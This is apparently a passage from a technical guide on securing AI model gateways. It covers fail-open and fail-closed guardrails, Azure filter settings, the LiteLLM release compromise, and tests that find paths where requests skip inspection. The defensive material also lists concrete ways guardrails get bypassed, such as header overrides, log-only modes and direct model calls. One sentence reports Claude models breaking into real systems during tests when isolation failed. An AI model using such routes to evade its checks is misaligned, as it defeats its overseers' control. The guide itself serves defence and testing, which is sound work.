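Fallback routes can change which check applies. On Azure, each model deployment has its own guardrail setting, so a gateway that switches to a second deployment may end up with a weaker filter. A gateway should also never treat a block as an outage. Azure returns an HTTP 400 error when its filter blocks a prompt, so a gateway that tries another model after any error would send the blocked prompt to the next one. PayPal's gateway avoids this by retrying only after connection failures and service-unavailable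 responses.

### PayPal's failure table

Sasidharan and colleagues asked of every component in PayPal's gateway what should happen to a request if that component breaks. Their answers were:

| What fails | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Control service, which checks identity and policy | The gateway rejects the request |
| Evaluation of an access rule | The gateway denies access |
| Evaluation of a spending rule | The gateway denies the request if it enforces the rule, and only logs the error if the rule is in shadow mode |
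| Data-protection check | The gateway doesn't send the request |
| Model registry or policy is invalid at start-up | The process refuses to start |
| A new policy doesn't load | The gateway keeps the last working version |
| Metrics service | Traffic continues |
| Caller disconnects during a reply | The gateway still writes the usage record |

Access control and data protection fail closed, on the view that a rule shouldn't silently stop applying during an outage. Telemetry fails open because losing some measurements shouldn't stop everyone's work. Shadow mode tests a new rule on real traffic without enforcing it, which reduces the risk that a faulty budget rule cuts off the whole company.

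Keeping the last working policy lets traffic continue under rules that somebody reviewed, but a permission that an administrator has just revoked stays in force until the new version loads. PayPal's management interface shows the saved and enforced versions separately, so the administrator can see whether the change is live.

Letting requests through when telemetry fails is also a problem if the operator relies on logs to find uninspected requests. PayPal originally sent usage events through an in-memory queue, which lost records without warning when it filled up or a server shut down. PayPal now uses the proxy's access log, which records requests even when the control service is down. Records of guardrail verdicts need similar protection against loss.

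Failing closed doesn't have to mean frequent outages. PayPal reports 99.999% availability, or about 26 seconds of downtime in 30 days, though this is its own service measure and only some use cases need the data-protection check. During updates, PayPal starts a full set of new control services before stopping the old ones. Otherwise, a gateway that fails closed could reject requests during every code deployment.

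### Azure's built-in filter fails open

Azure OpenAI has a built-in content filter for prompts and replies. The 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* stated that if the filter was down or couldn't finish in time, the request would still go through unfiltered. A later, undated version, *Content filtering overview*, describes the same behaviour, so operators should assume it still holds.

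An unfiltered reply arrives with the ordinary success code, HTTP 200, and can have a normal finish reason. The sign that the filter didn't run is an error inside the response:

```json
"content_filter_results": {
  "error": {
    "code": "content_filter_error",
    "message": "The contents are not filtered"
  }
}
```

This field's name is inconsistent. The 2024 page called it `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". A response that a user posted on Microsoft Tech Community contained both names, with the error under the old one and nothing under the new one. A program that checked for the error only under the new name, where Microsoft now documents it, would have accepted that response as filtered.

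Releasing a reply only if the response contains an actual result for each expected category, such as violence or self-harm, is safer. Azure returns those results only when the annotations setting is on. The gateway then fails closed for replies even though Azure's filter fails open. With streaming, the gateway would have to hold the text until the results arrived.

The gateway can also call Azure's classifiers itself, through a separate service, Azure AI Content Safety. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, part of the documentation for the AISIX gateway, shows a `fail_open` setting that is false by default, so an error or timeout blocks the request. The sample request sets `enabled` to false, so anyone who copies it must then turn the guardrail on.

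### What failing closed costs

If every component has to work for a request to succeed, and failures are independent, the availability of the whole is the product of the parts. Suppose the gateway is available 99.99% of the time, the guardrail 99.9%, the judge 99.5% and the model 99.9%:

$$0.9999 \times 0.999 \times 0.995 \times 0.999 \approx 0.9929$$

The service is therefore down about 0.71% of the time, or 5.1 hours in 30 days. The judge accounts for most of that. The operator could let requests through when the judge is down, or add a second judge:

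| Design | Availability | Down in 30 days | Unjudged, per million requests served |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge, fail closed | 99.29% | 5.1 hours | 0 |
| One judge, fail open on the judge alone | 99.79% | 1.5 hours | about 5,000 |
| Two judges, fail open if both are down | 99.79% | 1.5 hours | about 25 |
| Two judges, fail closed if both are down | 99.79% | 1.5 hours | 0 |

Two judges are better if the operator can afford them. Both are down at once only $0.005^2$ of the time, or about one minute in 30 days, so failing closed when that happens causes almost no downtime.

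The 5,000 unjudged requests would also all come during about 3.6 hours of judge outages a month, when nothing gets judged. At 20 requests a second, about 259,000 requests a month would go unjudged.

The calculation for two judges holds only if their failures are independent, which is rarely the case. If both run in one cluster, use one credential or get the same faulty update, they can fail together. Suppose a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each judge's downtime. Both are then down at once for about 22 minutes in 30 days instead of one minute, and total downtime rises to about 1.9 hours. That is still much less than 5.1 hours, but separate hardware and staggered updates are worthwhile.

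### When failing open is defensible

Failing open is reasonable when an unjudged reply would do little harm and other checks still run. An internal assistant that summarises public documents might have a fixed guardrail for personal data and a judge that keeps it on topic. If the judge stops working for ten minutes, some employees might get off-topic answers. Blocking can also do harm, for example if a hospital's translation tool stops working at night.

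Failing open is much harder to defend when the harm can't be undone. A check that keeps customer records from an outside provider should fail closed, and so should a check on an agent that can make payments or a judge that is the only thing inspecting the text.

The gateway could also offer a limited service while the judge is down. It could allow plain answers but refuse tool calls, or send prompts only to a model that the company hosts itself. Most users would still have a working service, and the riskiest requests would wait until the judge is back.

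The gateway should distinguish between a judge that is down and one that fails on a single request. If the judge handles other requests but times out on a particular prompt, the prompt may be the cause, perhaps because it is very long. Failing open in that case would let a consumer choose which prompts skip the judge. The gateway should reject that request, and only a general outage should trigger the exception.

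The exception should cover a single named check, alert someone immediately and expire automatically after a set time, such as 15 minutes. If the company's data rules allow it, the gateway can also store the unjudged text for the judge to evaluate later.

### Settings that weaken inspection

A guardrail can work properly and still protect nothing because of its configuration. In Databricks' Log mode, a guardrail evaluates text and records the result but never blocks or changes the text. This is useful for trying out a new check, but personal data that the guardrail is meant to mask goes through unmasked, and requests pass silently if the judge fails. A crossed-out shield marks this mode in the list of guardrails, but it is easy to overlook months after a trial was supposed to end.

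According to Microsoft, a request to Azure can name a guardrail in the `x-policy-id` header, and that guardrail overrides the deployment's own for that call. A volunteer's answer in *Updates to content filtering* (Donoher, 2025), a question on Microsoft's forum, dates the header to February 2025 and recommends it for comparing filters. In production, a consumer could use it to select a weaker guardrail created for a test. The gateway should therefore remove the header from incoming requests and set its own if it needs one. This works only if consumers have no provider credential and can't call Azure directly.

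Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn detection off completely, but they can still raise the severity at which the filter acts. The documentation makes this setting easy to get wrong. Microsoft describes "High" as flagging only the most severe content but labels it "Most restrictive". On the 2024 page, the strictest configuration is instead the one that filters at all three severities (low, medium and high). The description of what each setting flags is a better guide than the label, and a test with a mildly violent sentence will show how the setting behaves.

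PayPal's data-protection check depends partly on a flag in each request. Sasidharan and colleagues don't explain what happens if an application omits the flag. In a similar design, the gateway should apply the check whenever the use case requires it, whatever the request contains.

A provider can also change its filter without telling customers. In July 2025, Azure's filter blocked Donoher's prompt about workplace incidents about 60% of the time. A few weeks later the prompt passed consistently, although Donoher had changed neither it nor the settings. According to the answer on the forum, Microsoft publishes no changelog for these classifiers. This change removed what looked like a false alarm, but the next one could let through something the filter used to catch.

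### Who may change the settings, and who reviews them

Application teams want their requests to succeed, so they shouldn't be able to loosen the checks on those requests, and neither should agents. On Azure, editing a guardrail requires at least the Foundry Account Owner role, and a newly assigned guardrail takes effect immediately. Microsoft's instructions include no approval step. A company can add one by keeping guardrail settings in a reviewed file and allowing only a deployment program to apply them through Azure's management interface.

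PayPal's control plane has more review built in. An administrator of a business unit can switch off a model for that unit without approval, but a platform administrator must approve changes to a spending cap unless the platform allows automatic approval. Nobody can approve their own request. The system can also tie an approval to the exact changes the reviewer saw, so the approval no longer applies if someone edits the request afterwards. It records policy changes in an append-only log.

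Sasidharan and colleagues describe approvals only for changes from business units. Platform administrators have wider powers, so a company that copies the design should have a second person review their changes too. For guardrails, it makes sense to require more review for a change that weakens a check than for one that strengthens it:

| Change | Who makes it | Review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a check or make one stricter | Guardrail team | A log-only trial, then one reviewer |
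| Loosen a threshold, exempt a consumer or let a check fail open | Guardrail team | Approval from the security team beforehand, with an end date |
| Switch off a check in an emergency | On-call engineer | A second engineer at the time; the check comes back on automatically |
| Change the approval rules themselves | Two named security staff | A fresh login with a physical key, and an alert to all other approvers |

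The last row may seem excessive, but LiteLLM's experience in October 2026 suggests otherwise.

### How an intruder published a malicious LiteLLM release

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the intrusion to a leaked key. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file that contained the master key to an internal system for running agents. The company noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but didn't revoke the master key.

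On 10 October, an intruder used the key to enter that system and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. The token gave full control of every repository, and the intruder used it to collect more credentials, including tokens from two engineers.

The intruder next targeted the repository that controls releases. Its strict approval rules stopped the first attempt to change it, so the intruder used the owner's token to disable those rules. Publishing a release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed that requirement days earlier to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The intruder had two engineers' tokens and used one to start a release and the other to approve it.

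Requiring two people therefore didn't help, because the system only checked for two tokens. The physical device would have been a better barrier, although Wang points out that the owner's token could have removed that requirement too. The theft also bypassed the second login factor, because GitHub had issued the token after the owner completed that step and didn't require it again for sensitive changes. A guardrail's control plane could have the same weakness if a long-lived administrator token can both change a check and disable the rule that requires review.

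The malicious version appeared on 21 October at 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM froze it on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, within two hours and removed the container images about an hour later. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports an estimate by the security company Wiz that the package was downloaded about 49,000 times. Automated systems can download the same package repeatedly, so this figure is not a count of victims, and no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach as of 26 October. But within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models they could use.

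### Which zone rules limit the damage

LiteLLM has also had serious flaws in its own code. One, in the part that checks API keys, let an outsider without a valid key read the gateway's database and possibly change it, according to Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) cites attacks about 36 hours after the flaw became public. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* (2026) shows that the US government's cybersecurity agency added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 8 May, with a fix due by 11 May.

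Another flaw was in LiteLLM's custom guardrails, which administrators write as code. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that anyone with permission to edit one could run commands on the gateway's machine with full privileges, and that an intruder could then steal its cloud credentials. The paper also reports a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, of which 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login. In October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported further flaws.

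Someone who takes over a gateway gains everything the gateway is allowed to do. Zone rules and credentials can still limit how far the intruder gets:

| What the intruder gains | What limits it |
| --- | --- |
| Provider credentials | Short-lived credentials that the provider accepts only through the company's private endpoint |
| Readable prompts and replies | A separate gateway for sensitive data, and little stored text |
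| Model calls without inspection | A guardrail in line or enforced by the provider |
| Tool calls in a user's name | Tools that verify the user's signed token themselves, and human approval for large actions |
| Connections to other machines | Outbound rules that allow only the guardrail, model, tools and log store |
| A way to send stolen data out | Outbound rules that allow only approved provider addresses |

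An earlier attack on LiteLLM shows why the last row matters. In March 2026, two malicious versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The address looks genuine but isn't affiliated with the company, so an engineer skimming the logs might not have questioned it. A default-deny outbound rule would have blocked the connection. The operator would still need to replace the secrets, in case they had leaked by another route.

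A private endpoint with public access disabled matters more for the October attack because it keeps outsiders from using stolen credentials, but it doesn't stop an intruder who is still inside the gateway.

The code-running flaw is a good reason to make the gateway's management pages reachable only from administrators' workstations. Custom guardrail code should also run in the guardrail zone, away from the provider credentials. Neither measure would have stopped the key-checking flaw, because attackers exploited it through the same address that receives ordinary prompts. Accepting connections only from the consumer zone would have kept out strangers on the internet, but fixing the flaw required the update.

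Waiting a day before installing any new version would have avoided both malicious releases, since LiteLLM or PyPI withdrew each within hours. But a long delay would have been dangerous with the key-checking flaw, which attackers exploited within about a day and a half. A company can delay routine updates and let a named person approve urgent security fixes sooner, after checking the release's signature and source. A signature alone might not have exposed the malicious version in October, because it came from LiteLLM's own release system.

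### Does a gateway make things worse by concentrating risk?

Sasidharan and colleagues concede that PayPal's gateway concentrates risk because it handles credentials for every provider. They conclude that it needs as much protection as the most sensitive workload it serves. Someone could reasonably object that leaving each application to hold its own credentials would be safer, because no single break-in would expose them all.

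Suppose $n$ applications each hold one key, and each has a probability $p$ of losing it in a year. The company loses an average of $np$ keys a year. If a gateway holds all $n$ keys instead, and has a probability $q$ of a break-in that exposes them in a year, the average loss is $nq$. The gateway therefore reduces the average loss if it is less likely to be compromised than a typical application. With 100 applications, $p = 1\%$ and $q = 0.2\%$ (invented figures), the average falls from one key a year to 0.2. But a break-in at the gateway exposes all 100 keys at once.

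A gateway is probably safer than the average application if it has a dedicated security team, but not if it has a default master key. Centralising keys also makes recovery faster, because the company knows where they are and can revoke them together.

The LiteLLM attacks are also weaker evidence for the objection than they first appear. LiteLLM is a library as well as a gateway, and applications can install it to call providers directly. In March, the malicious versions reached people who installed the Python package, sometimes because another tool depended on it, while the official gateway image was unaffected. In October, the malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. Companies without a gateway were exposed too, and their keys were spread over more machines.

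The objection is strongest for a company that couldn't tolerate losing everything at once. Such a company can run separate gateways for, say, customer data and general office use, each with its own credentials, administrators and network rules. The gateways shouldn't all install a new version on the same day.

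## Test that no bypass exists and keep it so

A firewall rule or guardrail setting can look right in a configuration file but have no effect. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that the tests had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's practices, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), now include verifying a test's isolation before every run.

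A company should do the same with its zones before the first user connects. The acceptance procedure has five steps:

1. Compare the route map with the live configuration.
2. Run negative tests from every zone. A negative test passes only if a forbidden connection fails.
3. Send harmless marked requests that the guardrail must block.
4. Stop the guardrail, then the judge, and check what happens to traffic.
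5. Repeat the tests after each change.

The table lists the tests for steps 2 to 4:

| Starting point | Action | Expected result | What a failure means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A consumer, through the gateway | Send an ordinary prompt | The model answers | The service is down, so the negative tests prove nothing |
| Each kind of consumer, with a credential the model accepts | Send a prompt straight to the model over IPv4, then IPv6 | No connection | The route is open, and only the credential protects the model |
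| Each kind of consumer, with a credential the judge accepts | Send a prompt straight to the judge | No connection | Consumers can reach a model that has no guardrail |
| The judge and each tool server | Send a prompt to the model | No connection | Text could reach the model through a component that shouldn't relay it |
| The model server | Connect to a public website and to a machine in the consumer zone | No connection | Replies can leave without the output check |
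| Another program in the gateway zone, without the gateway's certificate | Send a prompt to the model | The model server refuses the caller | The model server trusts an address without checking identity |
| Outside the company's network, with a valid provider credential | Call the hosted model | The provider refuses | A stolen credential works from anywhere |
| A consumer, through the gateway | Send a marked prompt | A refusal, and no marker in the model's log | The input guardrail is off or only records problems |
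| A consumer, through the gateway | Ask for a reply that contains a marker | A refusal without the marker | The output guardrail is off or skips this type of reply |
| A consumer, with the guardrail stopped | Send an ordinary prompt | A refusal, and nothing new in the model's log | The gateway fails open |
| A consumer, with only the judge stopped | Send an ordinary prompt | A refusal, or an approved exception with an alert | The guardrail passes text that nothing has judged |
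| All consumers, with the gateway stopped | Leave applications running and watch the model's log | No new requests | An application has a second address for the model |

### Compare the route map with the live configuration

The comparison starts with an export of everything that creates an edge, including firewall rules, network policies, load balancers, private endpoints, role assignments and active keys. If $E_{\text{map}}$ is the set of edges on the map and $E_{\text{live}}$ is the set that the live configuration allows, then

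$$\text{unplanned} = E_{\text{live}} \setminus E_{\text{map}} \qquad \text{missing} = E_{\text{map}} \setminus E_{\text{live}}$$

Any unplanned edge could be a bypass. A missing edge usually means the map is out of date or something is broken. The operator then reruns the deletion check on the live edges.

The export has to come from the running system, because the file that a team meant to apply may differ from the rules in force. *Sandbox Network Isolation* gives an example from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR's Hawk platform runs agents in sandboxes that have no internet access by default. Hawk doesn't yet probe a sandbox automatically before a sensitive run, so METR tells users to read the final rules that Hawk generates. In sandboxes that use Hawk's proxy, the usual list of allowed domains is empty, and the real list is in a separate policy. Someone who read only the first list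 would wrongly conclude that the sandbox was offline.

### What cloud reachability analysers leave out

The large cloud providers offer tools that work out which connections a configuration allows. AWS's *Reachability Analyzer*, AWS's *Network Access Analyzer* and the network verifier from Microsoft reason from the configuration alone and send no packets. The tool in Google Cloud's *Connectivity Tests overview* does the same but also sends real probes on some routes. All of them are useful for the comparison above, but each has gaps:

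| Tool | What it does not model |
| --- | --- |
| AWS Reachability Analyzer | Firewall rules based on domain lists or written for Suricata, a traffic-inspection program; whether the destination is working |
| AWS Network Access Analyzer | All network firewall rules; routes that cross the internet between two private networks; servers set up to forward traffic |
| Azure network verifier | Azure Firewall rules that go beyond addresses and ports; any service missing from Microsoft's list |
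| Google Connectivity Tests | Networks outside Google Cloud; virtual machines that act as routers or firewalls |

These gaps can cause false alarms as well as missed routes. Because Network Access Analyzer ignores firewall rules, it may report a path that the firewall blocks. It also returns a representative set of paths instead of all of them, so an operator has to close the listed paths and rerun it until the list is empty.

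When Reachability Analyzer finds that a forbidden path is blocked, it also identifies a component that blocks it, which is worth checking. If the path is blocked by a missing route rather than by the model's firewall rule, the model could become reachable as soon as someone adds that route for another purpose.

Microsoft's verifier accepts virtual machines, subnets, the internet and a few storage and database services as destinations, but not Foundry. For a model on Foundry, an operator could instead analyse the subnet that contains the private endpoint, though that subnet needs at least one running virtual machine. An administrator can let someone run analyses without giving them access to the rest of the network manager, so an auditor can check the network without being able to change it.

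Google Cloud labels a destination "reachable" if at least 95% of its live probes arrive and "partially reachable" if some arrive but fewer than 95%. When the test is meant to confirm that traffic is blocked, both results are failures, because even one delivered probe shows that a route exists. If a load balancer has several servers behind it, an "unreachable" result doesn't prove that all of them are blocked, because each probe goes to a random server and some servers may get none.

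An engineer who closes a route and reruns the analysis immediately could also get a result for the old rules. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Connectivity Tests* gives a delay of 20 to 120 seconds before the analysis includes a new configuration, and up to 15 minutes for its Kubernetes service.

### Negative tests need working credentials

The seven-zone layout has 42 ordered pairs of zones. Its connection table allows some traffic in 17 of them, mostly because administrators can log in to every zone and every zone can send logs. The other 25 should have no connection. Testing each of those over IPv4 and IPv6 takes 50 tests, which a script can run in a few minutes. For the 17 permitted pairs, the script should try ports that the table doesn't list.

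Testing from one machine per zone isn't always enough. On Kubernetes, a policy may cover some pods and miss others, so the tests should start from each kind of consumer, including a pod on the host network. Cisco defined a useful test for its lab system, though it had not yet collected evidence from the test. A pod in a newly created namespace tries to reach a model, and the attempt must fail until someone adds a rule that allows it. This tests default deny itself, whereas a test from an existing notebook might pass only because someone once wrote a rule blocking that notebook.

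The tester should use a credential that the model accepts. A call with a bad credential fails even when the route is wide open. If the tester then records "access denied" as a pass, the model is one leaked key away from a bypass. The type of failure matters:

| Result of a direct call | What it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Timeout | A firewall probably dropped the connection, and its log should have an entry |
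| "Connection refused" | A firewall rejected the call, or it reached a machine where nothing was listening on that port |
| Certificate error from the model server | The route is open |
| HTTP 401 or 403 from the model server | The route is open, and the server rejected the credential or its permissions |
| An answer from the model | The route is open and the credential works |

Copying the gateway's own credential to a notebook for the test would create the kind of bypass the test is meant to find. It is safer to issue a separate credential that expires within an hour and to revoke it when the test ends. The credential check also needs its own test, run from a place that can reach the model server over the network. A temporary program in the gateway zone can call the model with a consumer's ordinary credential, which the model server should refuse. Someone then has to remove the program.

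Testers should check for a bypass by sending a real prompt rather than relying on a port scan. In some of METR's sandboxes, the proxy accepts a connection before it has reached the destination, so a scan finds every port open. A timeout doesn't prove that the firewall blocked the prompt, because a mistyped address also produces one. The tester should therefore confirm that the same prompt works through the gateway and look for the refusal in the firewall's log. Cisco's second planned test requires this kind of evidence. The test is an attempt to move from one workload to another, and it passes only if the network refuses the connection and logs the verdict. Cisco's flow records also name the policy behind each decision, so a tester can confirm that the intended rule blocked the connection.

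### Send marked requests that must be blocked

A marked request is an ordinary, harmless prompt that contains a unique string, such as `ZONE-TEST-4821`. The operator adds a fixed rule to the guardrail that blocks any text with the prefix `ZONE-TEST-`. This tests the path separately from the classifier's accuracy. If the marker gets through, a classifier error can't be the reason, because the rule only matches a fixed string.

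Besides the refusal sent to the consumer, the test should find a "block" verdict for the marker in the guardrail's log and no trace of the marker in the model's log. A gateway that checks prompts while the model is already processing them would leave the marker in the model's log, even though the consumer gets a refusal. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the check is meant to keep text from reaching the model.

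A prompt that tests the output guardrail must not contain the marker, or the input guardrail will block it. The tester can ask the model to join `ZONE`, `TEST` and a number with hyphens, so the full marker appears only in the reply.

A marker in the latest user message tests only one of the places where text can enter. The same test should also put markers in the system prompt, an earlier message, a retrieved document, a tool result, the second part of a multi-part message, and a batch file, and it should run with streaming on and off. Each position that fails is a gap like those in the products above, where the judge receives less text than the model does.

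A fixed rule may block the marker before the judge runs, so the judge needs a different test. The operator can send a harmless request that the judge's criteria clearly forbid, such as asking a travel assistant for a recipe, and then check the log for the judge's own verdict.

### Stop the guardrail, then the judge

The outage tests check whether the system follows the failure rules the operator chose. The operator should run them first in a staging environment, then in production during an announced period of low traffic.

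The guardrail and the judge need separate tests. Stopping the guardrail tests only how the gateway behaves without it, because nothing then calls the judge. Stopping the judge while the guardrail keeps running tests how the guardrail behaves without a verdict. Each test passes only if the model's log has no record of the prompt, because an application can display an error after the model has already processed the text.

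A stopped service usually fails fast, but a slow one may not, so the operator should also delay the judge past its time limit. The operator should also have the judge return a verdict in the wrong format. *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (AI in Testing Daily, 2026), a short practitioners' checklist, suggests causing the outage during an active chat. This makes sense for streamed replies, because part of a reply may already be on the user's screen when the check fails.

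Stopping the gateway is inconvenient but also worth doing, because it exposes any application that falls back on a second model address. That application's requests would appear in the model's log within minutes.

### Bonn's automated tests

The hospital system in Bonn has an automated suite that tests the running system as well as its settings. According to Nowak and colleagues, it checks that:

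- containers cannot reach public addresses by ping or HTTPS
- the host's firewall rules match the expected rules exactly, including the specific addresses and ports of any permitted exceptions
- the ingress proxy admits only listed addresses and refuses the rest
- connections use an acceptable version of TLS, both in the settings and when a connection is made
- each container is attached to the expected networks, and the host exposes only the expected ports
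- the system stops the containers if a forbidden outbound connection becomes possible

The system passed every test, and its monitoring detected no breach of the network boundaries during the pilot week. The hospital's information security officer also required a live audit before approving the system.

These are strong results for the controls the suite covers. An exact comparison of the firewall rules would reveal an extra "allow" line that a few connection attempts might miss, and the connection attempts would reveal a rule that exists but doesn't work. The last check is unusual and valuable because it tests the response to a failure. The suite can also run after each update, and the hospital has published it with the rest of the deployment package.

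The suite can find only the problems that someone thought to test for. It mostly tests whether data can leave the hospital, and the system has no guardrail, so a pass doesn't show that anything inspected a prompt. A hospital that added a gateway in front of the model would need a new test to check that the chat application can't call the model directly.

The pilot week without incidents is much weaker evidence than the automated tests, since even its busiest hour had only 40 requests. If breaches occurred at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per day, the chance of none in seven days would be $e^{-7\lambda}$, which is above 5% for any rate below about 0.43. A week without breaches is therefore compatible with an average of one roughly every two and a half days. The monitor could also have missed a breach.

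### Repeat the tests, because configurations drift

Configuration drift occurs when a live system gradually departs from its approved design, often through changes that each seemed reasonable, such as an emergency rule that nobody removed.

In the payment-card industry, service providers that use network segmentation to isolate card data must test it at least every six months and after any change to the segmentation methods, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*. The tests must cover every segmentation method in use.

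For an AI deployment, the second half of that rule matters more than the first. A route that opens at a random time stays open for half the testing interval on average before a scheduled test finds it, which is three months with six-monthly tests and 12 hours with nightly ones. The connection tests take little effort, so they can run every night and after each change to a network rule, credential, gateway version or model. The outage tests are more disruptive, so they might run monthly and after changes to the gateway, guardrail or judge. Scheduled runs are necessary even when nobody has changed anything, because a provider can add an endpoint or alter a default.

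The results need to be stored permanently. AWS deletes each Reachability Analyzer result after 120 days, so a company that tests every six months would lose one result before producing the next.

Nightly tests still miss short openings. If someone opens a route for two hours at a random time, a nightly test has only about an 8% chance of catching it. Comparing logs can catch the opening afterwards, because the comparison covers every request.

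### Reconcile the model's log with the gateway's

The comparison uses three sets of records for the same period:

| Record | Number of requests |
| --- | --- |
| Requests in the model's log | 1,000,000 |
| Of those, requests that the gateway forwarded | 998,700 |
| Of those, requests with a guardrail verdict | 998,200 |

The differences are the two kinds of uninspected request:

$$1{,}000{,}000 - 998{,}700 = 1{,}300 \quad \text{bypassed the gateway}$$

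$$998{,}700 - 998{,}200 = 500 \quad \text{passed through the gateway unchecked}$$

Together they make up 0.18% of the traffic, which would be invisible on a chart of daily totals.

Subtraction works here only because each figure counts a part of the one above it. Raw totals from separate logs can mislead. Suppose the gateway also tried to forward 200 requests that never reached the model because the connection failed. Its log would then contain 998,900 entries, and subtracting totals would give 1,100 bypasses instead of 1,300. The operator has to match individual requests:

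```
for each request m in the model's log:
    find the gateway entry with the same ID
    if there is none, or m's ID was already used:   path bypass
    else if the guardrail's log has no verdict:     unchecked
    else if the verdict is "block":                 not enforced
```

The last line catches a guardrail left in a mode that records problems without blocking them. Replies need a second comparison against the output guardrail's verdicts.

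#### Request IDs and retries

The gateway should create a random ID for each request, discard any ID the consumer supplied, and send the new one to both the guardrail and the model. An ID that appears twice in the model's log needs investigation, because a direct caller could have copied it from a legitimate request.

Calls to hosted models need some way to carry the ID. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution* (2026) describes tags that a caller can attach to each model call, which then appear in Bedrock's invocation log. Companies use these tags to divide costs between teams, but a gateway could put its request ID in one. The gateway can also save the ID the provider assigns. That ID is harder to forge because the caller doesn't choose it, but the gateway might never receive it if the connection breaks.

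Retries cause false alarms if the gateway records one entry per consumer request and the model records every attempt. A request that needed a second attempt then leaves an extra entry in the model's log, which looks like a bypass. Numbering the attempts, for example `81f3-1` and `81f3-2`, solves this. Both attempts can share one verdict if the text didn't change. The problem would be worst during an outage. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a study of faults in gateways such as LiteLLM, identifies provider failures as a trigger for "retry storms".

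In 2024, the security company Sysdig found that some failed calls to Bedrock had started to look successful in CloudTrail, AWS's record of calls to its services. An operator who filters the log by success or failure could get the wrong count. It is better to keep both successful and failed calls, because even a failed direct call shows that somebody tried to use the route.

A request can also look like a bypass if the gateway forwards it just before midnight and the model records it just after. Including a few extra minutes of the gateway's log at each end of the period being compared prevents this.

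#### Keep the model's log independent

If the gateway writes the log of model requests, a request that bypasses the gateway appears in neither log. In the example, both logs would contain 998,700 requests, so comparing them would reveal none of the 1,300 bypasses.

The model server or the provider has to produce its own log and deliver it without going through the gateway, and the gateway's administrators shouldn't be able to edit that log. The verdicts should also come from the guardrail's own log, because an intruder who controls the gateway could write "allow" beside a request that the guardrail never received.

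For Bedrock, AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a suitable log. AWS delivers it to the customer's storage, including the text of each prompt and reply. The customer has to switch it on in each region and should let few people read it, because it contains that text.

CloudTrail is another independent source, but its coverage differs between Bedrock's two endpoints. AWS classes model calls on `bedrock-runtime` as management events and those on `bedrock-mantle` as data events, which CloudTrail records only if the customer turns on logging for them. An audit with the default settings could therefore miss every call to `bedrock-mantle`, the endpoint that Bedrock's own guardrails don't cover. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* shows that logging guardrail evaluations also requires this setting.

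The sample record in AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* includes a field that shows whether the caller used a bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who has it. If the gateway always signs in with its cloud identity, any call made with a bearer token bypassed the gateway.

Guardrail logs can have the wrong defaults too. Cisco's product records only "deny" events until someone changes a setting. Blocked prompts never reach the model, so this comparison needs the "allow" verdicts, which the default leaves out. Under the default, all 998,700 forwarded requests would appear unchecked.

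An empty log can go unnoticed. Cisco warns that a mismatched cluster name can leave its network-flow display blank with no obvious error. To test the whole process, the operator can have an administrator send one approved prompt directly to the model from a maintenance session. If the next comparison doesn't report that prompt as a bypass, it would probably miss a real one.

#### Trace the 1,300 and the 500

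Grouping the unmatched requests by source address, credential and time usually narrows the cause. If most of the 1,300 came from one service account at two in the morning, a scheduled job is probably still using the model's old address. If they came from many addresses with one key, the key has probably leaked, and the operator should revoke it before investigating further.

The timing of the 500 is just as informative. If the gateway failed open, a 25-second guardrail outage at 20 requests a second would account for all of them. If they are spread evenly over the period, the gateway is more likely to be skipping the check for a particular model, request format or application. Fixing that means changing the gateway's settings, then sending a marked request in that same format to test the change.
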